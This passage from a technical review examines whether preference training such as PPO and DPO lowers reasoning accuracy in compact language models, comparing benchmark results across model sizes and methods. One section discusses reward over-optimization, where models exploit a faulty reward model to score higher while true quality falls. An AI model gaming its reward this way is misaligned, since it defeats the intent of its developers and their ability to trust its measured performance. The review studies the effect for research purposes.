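But almost all of the trend comes from that one model. Between the two compact sizes, 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, results get worse on SQuAD and DROP and better on QuAC, translation and SST. The DROP losses of 2.2 and 3.9 points are also too close to tell apart. These results show that a very large model can lose a lot of accuracy under PPO, but not that compact models lose more as they grow.

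### Why the two studies might disagree

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. The SFT models in this comparison are not the checkpoints PPO started from. SFT lowered the SQuAD score by 12.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.4 at 6 billion and 3.9 at 175 billion, which is the pattern the capacity argument predicts. The smallest PPO model was therefore compared with a much lower score. Against the base model, which is the baseline Bai and colleagues used, the PPO models score 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points lower on SQuAD at the same three sizes. Slightly more than half of the apparent trend between the smallest and largest models comes from the SFT scores, but the largest model still loses the most.

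The reward model is another possible cause. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for language models of every size, partly because larger reward models trained less stably. It was almost five times the size of their smallest language model but only about 1/29 the size of their largest. Bai and colleagues had the opposite mismatch. Their preference data consisted mostly of answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, so it suited large models best. In each study, the models that lost the most may have been those with the weakest reward signal.

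Test format is a more convincing explanation. Five of the seven benchmarks in Bai and colleagues' average are multiple choice, and the largest model did not lose accuracy on the two tests in the table with fixed options either. SST shows the same trend that Bai and colleagues found, with a large loss at the smallest size and a slight gain at the largest. TriviaQA, the test on which RLHF failed to help even Bai and colleagues' largest models, requires a written answer. Ouyang and colleagues scored tests with fixed options by comparing the options' probabilities, so the model didn't have to write anything. On the other tests, they cut the model's answer off at the first line break and compared it with a reference. A model that had learned to open with a full sentence would lose points only on the tests that require written answers.

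Whether the prompt includes worked examples matters less. The direction is the same without them, with PPO changing the SQuAD score by +8.5, +0.9 and −14.0 points relative to SFT. Unlike the other team, however, Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Mixing pretraining text into PPO also removes most of the trend. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the 175-billion-parameter model's SQuAD score with worked examples rose from 51.95 to 69.93, slightly above its base model's score. From the smallest model to the largest, the differences from the base model were then −0.5, +1.5 and +0.2 points on SQuAD, and −1.5, −0.7 and −1.9 on DROP, with no clear relation to size. On DROP without worked examples, however, the loss still grew with size, from 3.0 points to 9.3 and 12.3.

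### Over-optimization by model size

A large model might also lose more because it is better at finding answers that a fixed reward model overrates. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews research on this problem and finds mixed evidence. One earlier study found that over-optimization followed smooth curves that depended on the reward model's size and only weakly on the language model's, but it compared just two language models. Another found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods such as DPO. Outside language modelling, more capable agents have often exploited a faulty reward more thoroughly, ending with a higher measured reward and a lower true one.

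The first two findings give little support to the idea that size itself explains the 175-billion-parameter model's losses, and the second favours the capacity argument. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers also preferred the PPO models' answers to the SFT models' answers, which would be surprising if the PPO models had been heavily over-optimized. Studies of over-optimization usually score answers with a stronger reward model in place of human judgement, so they measure whether answers become less preferable. A model can lose accuracy in arithmetic without its answers becoming less preferable.

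More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derived how the achievable reward should grow with the preference data and with the effort spent optimizing:

$$R\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

M is the number of comparisons and K measures the optimization effort. Once K exceeds log M, the amount of data is the limit and further optimization achieves nothing. Gains from more data are slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M by only 41%. The predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters better than three alternative formulas, which suggests that reward models behave similarly across the compact range. But the experiments involved selecting or reweighting answers without training a language model, so they could not detect forgetting.

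### One set of methods at four sizes

Li's comparison, discussed above for its DPO results, is the closest recent attempt to vary only model size. Li applied the same methods to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, and the last column uses the more lenient scoring program.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
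|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

The winner changes at every size: IPO at 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO at 1.5 billion, SFT at 3 billion and SimPO at 7 billion. Li calls these changes "scale-dependent ranking inversions" and advises developers to test a method at the size they intend to release. SimPO changes rank most, from the worst preference method at the three smaller sizes to the best at 7 billion. It drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

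$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]-\gamma\right)$$

Here γ is the margin by which the winning answer should lead. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the quantity in square brackets must reach 5 for the winner to lead by the full margin. A typical token of the winning answer would then be about 148 times as probable as one in the losing answer. Training therefore keeps pushing apart pairs the model already ranks correctly, almost as strongly as pairs it ranks incorrectly. SimPO's poor results in the smaller models may be due to this setting as much as to the models' size.

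SimPO wins at 7 billion parameters under strict scoring, but its 2-point lead over DPO is within sampling error for two independent scores. Under the lenient scoring program, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO is second to last. The 7-billion-parameter results also predate Li's fix for a fault that made different seeds produce identical runs. The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported. SFT beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and lost to it by 5 to 7 points at 7 billion, depending on the scoring.

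Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA and the smaller ones in full, so LoRA could have caused the change. To check, Li repeated three methods at 3 billion parameters with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% with full training, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% with both. LoRA is therefore an unlikely cause, although only full training at 7 billion parameters could rule it out.

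Li also ranks model size as the most powerful factor, worth about 50 points. Among other results, Li cites the jump in DPO's score from 16.0% at 3 billion parameters to 83.9% at 7 billion. But the two models were already 65 points apart before DPO training, mostly because the smaller one failed to use the expected answer format.

The strict scores give little support to the capacity argument. DPO raised the GSM8K score at all four sizes, reducing the number of wrong answers by 18% at 0.5 billion parameters, 26% at 1.5 billion, 4% at 3 billion and 33% at 7 billion. Larger models may benefit more, although the 3-billion model is an exception. Skills outside mathematics barely changed at 7 billion parameters, where DPO lowered the average over ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande by 0.2 points. They also barely changed at 1.5 billion.

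Under lenient scoring, however, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 62.9% before training to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO. All three methods made it give the right number less often, although SFT and DPO made it use the expected format more often. Under strict scoring, DPO's 20-point loss appeared as a small gain. Since SFT did almost as much damage as DPO and SimPO, preference training is probably not the specific cause. A more likely cause is something the methods shared, such as the narrow set of problems or the learning rate. Li gives no lenient scores for the other starting models, so some of their gains could also hide a loss.

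The same training can also have opposite effects in different models of the same size, which a size threshold cannot explain. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored two 3-billion-parameter models on eight categories of task. DPO lowered SmolLM-3B's average from 4.84 to 4.70 but raised that of Llama-3.2-3B from 6.33 to 6.45. SmolLM's maths score fell from 7.30 to 7.10 and its reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 5.80, while Llama gained in maths and stayed level in reasoning. These differences are small, but ORPO lowered Llama's average to 2.12 and SmolLM's only to 4.70.

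### Is there a minimum useful size?

An older claim is that preference training adds little to models below a minimum size, given as either 1 billion or 7 billion parameters. This differs from the claim of an alignment tax, because a method can fail to help without causing harm.

The higher figure comes from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *KTO*, which introduced that method. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers were better than the target answers used for SFT. Up to 7 billion parameters, preference training gave "virtually no gains over SFT alone", and only the Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters won at least half of their comparisons.

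The judge considered helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so the result doesn't concern reasoning accuracy. The SFT examples were also a subset of the winning answers in the preference data, so the model had less left to learn in the second stage. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected larger gains from better base models or from SFT data less similar to the preference data.

Their other experiments support this. They trained an SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral for one pass over UltraFeedback. DPO raised its GSM8K score only from 39.0% to 40.0% and lowered its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 46.3% to 44.1%. KTO raised the SFT model's scores to 53.5% on GSM8K and 52.6% on BBH. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore gain a great deal after SFT, but how much depended on the method and its settings. Halving the weight that KTO gives to good answers cut the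 BBH score to 30.5%.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before KTO without SFT outperforms DPO without SFT. KTO did better in the Llama models, with significant leads at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly in any Pythia model. However, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, is bigger than the smallest Llama. Pretraining quality separates the two model families at least as well as size does.

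Bai and colleagues compared the benchmark results of RLHF models with those of pretrained models, and put the dividing line between harm and benefit at about 10 billion parameters. *Would I Lie To You?* (Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović, 2024) wrongly credits them with finding that SFT alone beats RLHF in smaller models and that RLHF helps only above 1 billion. For the claim that alignment harms reasoning, it cites *The Poison of Alignment* (2023), which it describes as concerning alignment during SFT. Neither cited source establishes that preference training after SFT needs at least 1 billion parameters to help.

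Their own experiment even contradicts it. They trained a 551-million-parameter model with SFT and then with a form of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs and keeps the weights close to the SFT checkpoint. Its average on seven common-sense tests rose from 53.0% to 57.1%, and its accuracy on the reading test RACE from 53.8% to 61.6%. However, many of the pairs set a correct option against a wrong one from the training questions of these same benchmarks, so the second stage was partly extra training for the tests.

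Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović support the capacity argument by comparing the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5. At 0.5 billion parameters, the chat version scored 3.4 points lower on the common-sense tests and 1.1 points lower on RACE. At 1.8 billion, the losses were 0.8 and 0.7 points, and the chat version gained 6.8 points on a set of language-understanding tasks. The losses shrank with size, as they expected, but the comparison includes only two sizes. It also covers all of post-training, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training caused the losses.

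One proposed way to avoid any such damage is to leave the model's output alone and add a small network, called a direct preference head, that scores several candidate answers and picks the best. In the 551-million-parameter model, choosing answers this way raised the common-sense average further, to 60.2%. The method suits compact models because generating several answers with them takes little computation.

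Results from newer compact models do not support a minimum size of 7 billion parameters. DPO on general chat data raised the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by more than 10 points over its SFT checkpoint. There is less evidence for models below 1 billion parameters. In Li's experiments, DPO improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model by 14 points, but SFT from the same starting point reached the same score. Preference training can clearly help a model of that size, but it may not help more than a simpler method.

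### A critical size in pretrained models

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, proposes another kind of threshold. Amin collected the scores of 63 base models from 16 families and compared each model with the next larger one in its family:

$$\gamma_{12}=\frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA score}}{\text{change in HellaSwag score}}$$

A negative value means that the larger model is better at choosing likely endings but more prone to common false beliefs. Amin calls a negative value an alignment tax and a positive value an alignment bonus. In the eight Pythia models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989. The sign changed at a critical size of about 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The critical size was 0.12 billion in the OPT family and 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3 showed no negative phase.

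These results compare pretrained models of different sizes, not one model before and after preference training, so they do not measure an alignment tax as defined here. A simpler explanation is that as models trained on web text grow, they may first become better at repeating popular mistakes. HellaSwag also tests common sense in a single step, so the result has little bearing on longer reasoning.

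The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did not show this trade-off after PPO. PPO raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 27% after SFT to 52%. The HellaSwag score changed by about 2 points at most, rising with worked examples and falling without them.

Amin's results are some indirect evidence that size is not the main variable. The critical size varies almost sixtyfold between model families, and the two abilities were weakly linked in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but strongly linked in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. Amin attributes the change mainly to better training data but acknowledges that other parts of the training recipe changed too.

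### Measuring the effort instead of the loss

Canale's own experiments ask how much training a model needs to become safer, and how that amount changes with size. The proposed law for each type of risk r is

$$B_r(N)=a_r\,N^{\alpha_r}$$

where N is the number of parameters and B_r, the "alignment burden", is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target. If α_r is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale registered the targets, the analysis and the decision rule publicly before running the main experiment.

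That experiment used seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained a LoRA adapter on each with the same settings until the model met a target, such as choosing the false answer on no more than 10% of TruthfulQA questions. A run counted as a success only if accuracy on MMLU stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

The computing power needed to correct false answers was almost the same at every model size, with an exponent of −0.05. For risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, it grew with size, with an exponent of 0.48. Because each example takes more computing power in a larger model, the number of examples needed fell with size in both cases. A model ten times as large needed about 9% as many examples to correct false answers and 30% as many to correct dispositions. The result for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's stated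 opinion, was too uncertain to classify.

The larger models' advantage on false answers comes partly from their starting point. The smallest model initially chose the false answer 53% of the time, while the largest did so 12% of the time, which was already close to the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent, measured the same way, rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and its interval became too wide to rule out effort growing in proportion to model size.

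The smallest models provide the only direct sign of an alignment tax. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost general ability as its answers improved, and it met the target in only one of six runs on these two risks. In a registered repeat with Qwen3, the 0.6-billion-parameter model never met either target. These results fit the capacity argument at the bottom of the compact range. However, Canale used fine-tuning on corrective examples instead of RLHF or DPO, and used MMLU only as a pass-or-fail check, so the size of the loss at each scale remains unmeasured.

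Canale's literature review reports that the alignment tax shrinks as models grow within the model families studied, and its table of results includes no contrary findings. The review cites Ouyang and colleagues as evidence that the tax exists but omits their largest model's losses on written answers.

Canale more usefully proposes measuring lost ability at a fixed level of safety. Ouyang and colleagues trained every size for the same number of episodes, which may change one model much more than another. Training each model to the same level of safety would make the losses comparable, and Canale would record gains as well as losses. The experiment would use at least five model sizes from one family, the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, all trained with the same data and recipe.

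It is difficult to estimate how the accuracy loss changes with size among compact models because their range, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, spans only a factor of 16. By Canale's formula for the precision of a fitted exponent, five sizes over that range give an interval about two thirds wider than five sizes over a factor of 100. Estimating the exponent to within 0.1 would require measuring the accuracy loss at each size to within about 7%.

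## Why multi-step reasoning can lose more than other tasks

Preference training often changes GSM8K scores more than scores on other tests. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback chat data with nine preference methods, and ran the same six tests before and after. The table gives the change under DPO, in points from each model's SFT checkpoint. For the "Instruct" models, that checkpoint is the developer's released assistant.

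| Test | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −6.4 | −0.2 | −7.7 | −18.9 |
| MMLU | −1.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| ARC | +3.0 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +3.0 |
| HellaSwag | +2.8 | +1.1 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +12.7 | −0.1 | +8.2 | +7.4 |

The Llama-3 assistant's GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8%, a drop of about ten times the standard error of the difference. Its MMLU score barely changed, and its scores on ARC and HellaSwag, which need little or no step-by-step reasoning, rose. The average over the six tests fell by only 1 point.

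The Mistral assistant kept its maths accuracy, so the loss is not universal. Results also conflict for Mistral after SFT. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered its GSM8K score by 6.4 points here, but raised it by 3.9 in Saeidi and colleagues' experiment and by 1.0 in Ethayarajh and colleagues'. All three experiments used the same pretrained model, preference data and algorithm, so the earlier SFT stage or the training settings must have made the difference. Meng and colleagues suggest the choice of data, the settings or a mismatch in how the test formatted its prompts as possible causes. A more specific cause they mention is that training may widen the gap in likelihood between a right and a wrong solution without making the right one more likely.

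### How a right solution becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's since training began. Suppose β is 0.1, and a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem start with log-probabilities of −50 and −52. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes of training.

| | Right solution | Wrong solution | DPO loss |
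|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −55 | −77 | 0.127 |
| Right one rises | −45 | −67 | 0.127 |

In the second row, the log-probability of the right solution has fallen by 5 and that of the wrong one by 25. The right solution has therefore gained 20 relative to the wrong one. Multiplying by β gives 2, so the loss is −log σ(2), or 0.127. The loss is much lower, but the model is now e⁵, or about 148, times less likely to write the right solution. In the third row, the model is about 148 times more likely to write the right solution, and the loss is the same.

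The loss does not favour the better of these outcomes. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that training can push the loss towards its minimum just by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer's probability. This is easy because the loss uses log probabilities, and a small cut in an already tiny probability changes its logarithm a lot.

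A fall of this kind does not necessarily make the model less accurate. If the correct solution has 100 tokens, the average token's probability drops from about 61% to 58%. The model could also word the same argument in many other ways, and accuracy suffers only if the lost probability goes to wrong answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

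They found both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the words whose probability rose most were harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, rose.

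Earlier researchers attributed displacement partly to limited model capacity. These results count against one version of that explanation, because one prompt with a one-word answer can hardly exhaust a model's capacity, yet the preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. The average drop was largest in the 8-billion-parameter model, not in the models with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

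### Why similar solutions carry more risk

A short derivation in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows when the preferred answer loses probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A small DPO step with learning rate η changes the preferred answer's log-probability by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,u\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

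where u is the weight that DPO gives the pair. The first term in the brackets is the direct push upwards. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it grows as the two gradients become more alike. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 1.2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the preferred answer gains. With a cosine of 0.9, it is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08 and the preferred answer loses. The rejected answer loses more in both cases, so the DPO loss falls either way.

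Two solutions to the same maths problem are likely to have similar gradients because they share most of their steps. As with the two cookie solutions earlier, an identical opening cancels out of the DPO update. The probability of the shared steps, which make up most of the correct solution, therefore changes only as a side effect of the update on later tokens.

According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Pal and colleagues (2024), who developed the Smaug models, observed that DPO can lower accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. Meng and colleagues repeat the Pal group's example of "2 + 2 = 4" against "2 + 2 = 5", where a single token makes the answer wrong.

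Razin and colleagues tested whether counting edits predicts displacement, and found that it doesn't. They proposed a measure based on the model's internal state instead. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors (the lists of numbers from which it predicts each next token) over the preferred answer, and H_l the same for the rejected one. Their score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

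This score has the same form as the bracket in the previous formula with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the preferred answer will lose probability. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception. When the pairs were grouped by number of edits instead, the preferred answers mostly gained probability.

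Pal and colleagues' account could still hold for mathematics. UltraFeedback's chat answers probably seldom differ by a single token, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that do. It does show that similarity in wording poorly predicts similarity inside the model. Pairs with high scores also often had a longer rejected answer, which fits the derivation because a longer answer tends to have a larger gradient.

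### What an SFT term restores

The usual remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer. In the invented example, dividing that loss by the solution's 100 tokens, as Pang and colleagues do, makes it 0.50 before training, 0.55 if the right solution becomes less likely and 0.45 if it becomes more likely. The total loss starts at 1.193 and falls to 0.677 if the right solution becomes less likely, or to 0.577 if it becomes more likely. The better outcome now has the lower loss, but displacement can still happen because it also reduces the total.

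Running SFT before DPO does not replace the SFT term in the DPO loss. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on the correct solutions and then ran plain DPO, those solutions lost probability even faster than without the extra SFT. The model scored 60.3% on GSM8K, slightly below plain DPO alone and far below DPO with the SFT term.

The SFT term can also be too strong. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings (β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1), it pushes the preferred answer up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, which risks overfitting and moving too far from the reference model. That calculation applies to an SFT loss summed over tokens. Pang and colleagues divide the loss by length, so a 100-token solution gets an SFT weight of 0.01, against 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. The SFT push becomes larger than DPO's only after the right solution's log-probability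 has risen by about 22 relative to the wrong one's. Even a small SFT term can matter, though, because DPO's upward and downward pushes nearly cancel on the steps the two solutions share.

Pal and colleagues' solution, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its starting probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]-\lambda\max\big(0,-\beta\,h_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

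In the example where both solutions fall, βh for the correct solution is −0.5. With λ at 5, the penalty lowers the quantity inside σ from 2 to −0.5, and the loss rises to 0.974, which is higher than before training. Cho and colleagues object that the penalty does nothing once the preferred answer's probability is back at its starting level, and that training can still reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely.

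Meng and colleagues' results allow a broader test, because four of their nine methods have an SFT term in the loss. They mention this only for ORPO, but the pattern extends beyond ORPO. The last column gives the share of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons that the Llama-3-Instruct model won, adjusted for answer length.

| Method | SFT term | GSM8K, Llama-3-Base (%) | GSM8K, Llama-3-Instruct (%) | Win rate, Llama-3-Instruct (%) |
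|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 46.3 | 68.7 | 26.0 |
| CPO | Yes | 46.9 | 67.4 | 28.9 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 48.8 | 66.6 | 26.9 |
| RRHF | Yes | 44.3 | 66.1 | 31.3 |
| ORPO | Yes | 50.0 | 64.6 | 28.5 |
| IPO | No | 22.7 | 58.2 | 35.6 |
| KTO | No | 39.0 | 57.0 | 33.1 |
| SimPO | No | 31.5 | 50.7 | 44.7 |
| DPO | No | 38.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | No | 39.3 | 43.9 | 41.1 |

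On both Llama models, every method with an SFT term preserved more maths accuracy than every method without one. Mistral after SFT followed this pattern less closely. RRHF lowered its GSM8K score from 28.1% to 4.8% despite having an SFT term, while KTO, which has no such term, raised the score to 38.5%.

But the methods with an SFT term also gained the least in win rate, so they may have preserved maths simply because they changed the model less. Meng and colleagues' second round on Llama-3-Instruct, which used preference labels from a better reward model, allows a closer comparison. SimPO scored 55.7% on GSM8K, and adding an SFT term raised this to 64.1%, recovering almost two thirds of the loss. The term also lowered scores by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA and 2.8 on ARC, both of which SimPO had raised. So it seems to weaken the effects of preference training generally, including the useful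 ones.

### How small errors compound

In a long solution, a slight loss of accuracy at each step can become a large loss on the final answer. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability pⁿ. The table compares a model that is right 98% of the time at each step with one that is right 96% of the time.

| Steps | Solved at 98% per step | Solved at 96% per step | Difference (points) |
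|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 8 | 85% | 72% | 13 |
| 10 | 82% | 66% | 15 |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the model never corrects itself and that any wrong step spoils the answer. Real models break the first two assumptions. A model that corrects half its mistakes would have an effective per-step accuracy of 98% instead of 96%. Errors also cluster on hard problems. If the model is always right on half the problems and 92% accurate per step on the rest, its average per-step accuracy is still 96%, but it solves 72% of ten-step problems instead of 66%.

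Compounding errors can explain why GSM8K is more sensitive than ARC, but not the whole loss in Llama-3-Instruct. Even if every GSM8K problem took eight steps, the maximum, a fall from 68.7% to 49.8% would require accuracy per step to drop almost 4 points, from 95.4% to 91.7%, yet the model's scores on short questions mostly rose. DPO must have damaged something specific to writing out arithmetic or to giving the answer in the form the test requires.

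### A large loss on a one-step task

The most carefully controlled result for a compact model shows that a task doesn't need many steps to lose a lot. In the company-filings experiment, Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO that averages log-probability over an answer's tokens:

$$\ell_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w))-(\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\big]\Big)-\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w)$$

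The last part is the SFT term. Both β and λ were 0.5. Of the 549 training pairs, 378 paired a detailed answer of about 200 words with a version about half as long that had its numbers and dates removed. The other 171 paired a command for a software tool with the same command using the wrong tool name. Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each, using eight training seeds.

| Task | What the model writes | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Change | 90% interval across seeds |
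|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Three details from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| Tool use | A structured command | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 |
| Routing | One of five labels for a query | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 |

Routing requires only a single label a few tokens long, yet scores fell by 30 points on average and by at least 17 with every seed. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the seeds before finalizing the analysis plan, but excluding those seeds makes the average drop slightly larger, at 32.5 points.

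Likelihood displacement on the training pairs can't explain this, because the SFT term kept the preferred answers at almost the same probability as before training. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from suppressing the rejected ones. But the correct answers to the test questions became less likely. Their log-probability per token fell by an average of 0.15 for extraction, 1.04 for tool use and 1.47 for routing. A drop of 1.47 per token makes a correct four-token label about 360 times less likely. An SFT term protects the answers it trains on, but it may not protect skills that are missing from the data.

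Missing data doesn't fully explain the damage either, since the preference pairs included no extraction examples and the model kept its extraction ability. Yuan suggests that the damage depends on how much a task's format differs from the long answers that dominated the training. Routing, which outputs only a label, differs the most. Three tasks are too few to separate the effect of format from other differences between them, and Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term to see how much it helped.

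Meng and colleagues' GSM8K losses are a useful comparison because in both cases most scores changed little and one collapsed. SimPO also uses per-token averages, but it has no SFT term. The Llama-3 assistant lost 18 points on GSM8K under SimPO, less than Yuan's model lost on routing. The number of steps is therefore only part of what makes a task vulnerable. Whether the preference data exercises the skill and whether the answer format is unusual may matter as much.

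### Training strength

If preference training damages reasoning, a developer might hope to find a strength that keeps most of the benefit at little cost. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, made the strength adjustable after training. They inserted one extra layer at the start of an SFT model, set so that it initially changed nothing, and trained only that layer with DPO on UltraFeedback. The model then processes each prompt with and without the extra layer and mixes the two sets of scores for the next token:

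$$\pi_\lambda=\text{softmax}\big[\lambda\,z_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{SFT}}\big]$$

z stands for the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Setting λ to 0 gives the SFT model, setting it to 1 gives the DPO model, and higher values exaggerate DPO's changes. In theory, setting λ to 2 approximates training with half the β.

Zhu and colleagues built models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested reasoning on the two largest. The win rates come from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with another language model as judge.

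| λ | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 8.3 | 57.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 30.5 | 60.1 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 45.1 | 60.7 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 29.8 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 34.3 |

The paper describes the effect on reasoning as a slight decrease. That is fair for MMLU, but Qwen lost 9.5 points on GSM8K at normal strength and 16.7 at double strength. Llama, a model of similar size trained with the same data and method, gained slightly at first and fell below its SFT score only at double strength.

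For Qwen, λ = 0.5 produced 60% of the gain in win rate with less than half the maths loss, while raising λ from 1.5 to 2 lowered the maths score by another 3.5 points without improving the win rate. A developer could choose a lower λ for maths questions than for conversation, since the original layers are unchanged and λ = 0 restores the SFT model exactly.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a less orderly relationship. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.1, and measured how strongly each preferred the right answer on a few short tests. In Mistral-7B, the average preference for the right answer on logic was negative at both ends of the range and slightly positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen interprets this as a sudden transition at a critical value of β.

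The evidence for a sharp transition is weak. The logic score averages three questions, and at β = 0.010 the model preferred the wrong answer on two of them. The positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13 at a nearby β. Pollanen also describes a larger β as stronger alignment pressure, but in the objective from which DPO is derived, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

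A second claim is that the damage persists after β is reduced. Models trained at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200 scored −0.12 on logic, compared with +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01 for 200 steps. But the first group trained for twice as many steps, and without a comparison at 0.01 for 400 steps, the longer training could explain the difference.

Pollanen's warning about choosing checkpoints is more useful. Developers often keep the checkpoint that best separates preferred from rejected answers. In LLaMA-2-7B, this separation had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score across the 13 settings, although the logic score hardly varied. In Mistral, the correlation was +0.27. The separation is therefore not a reliable sign of reasoning ability, as the invented example also shows.

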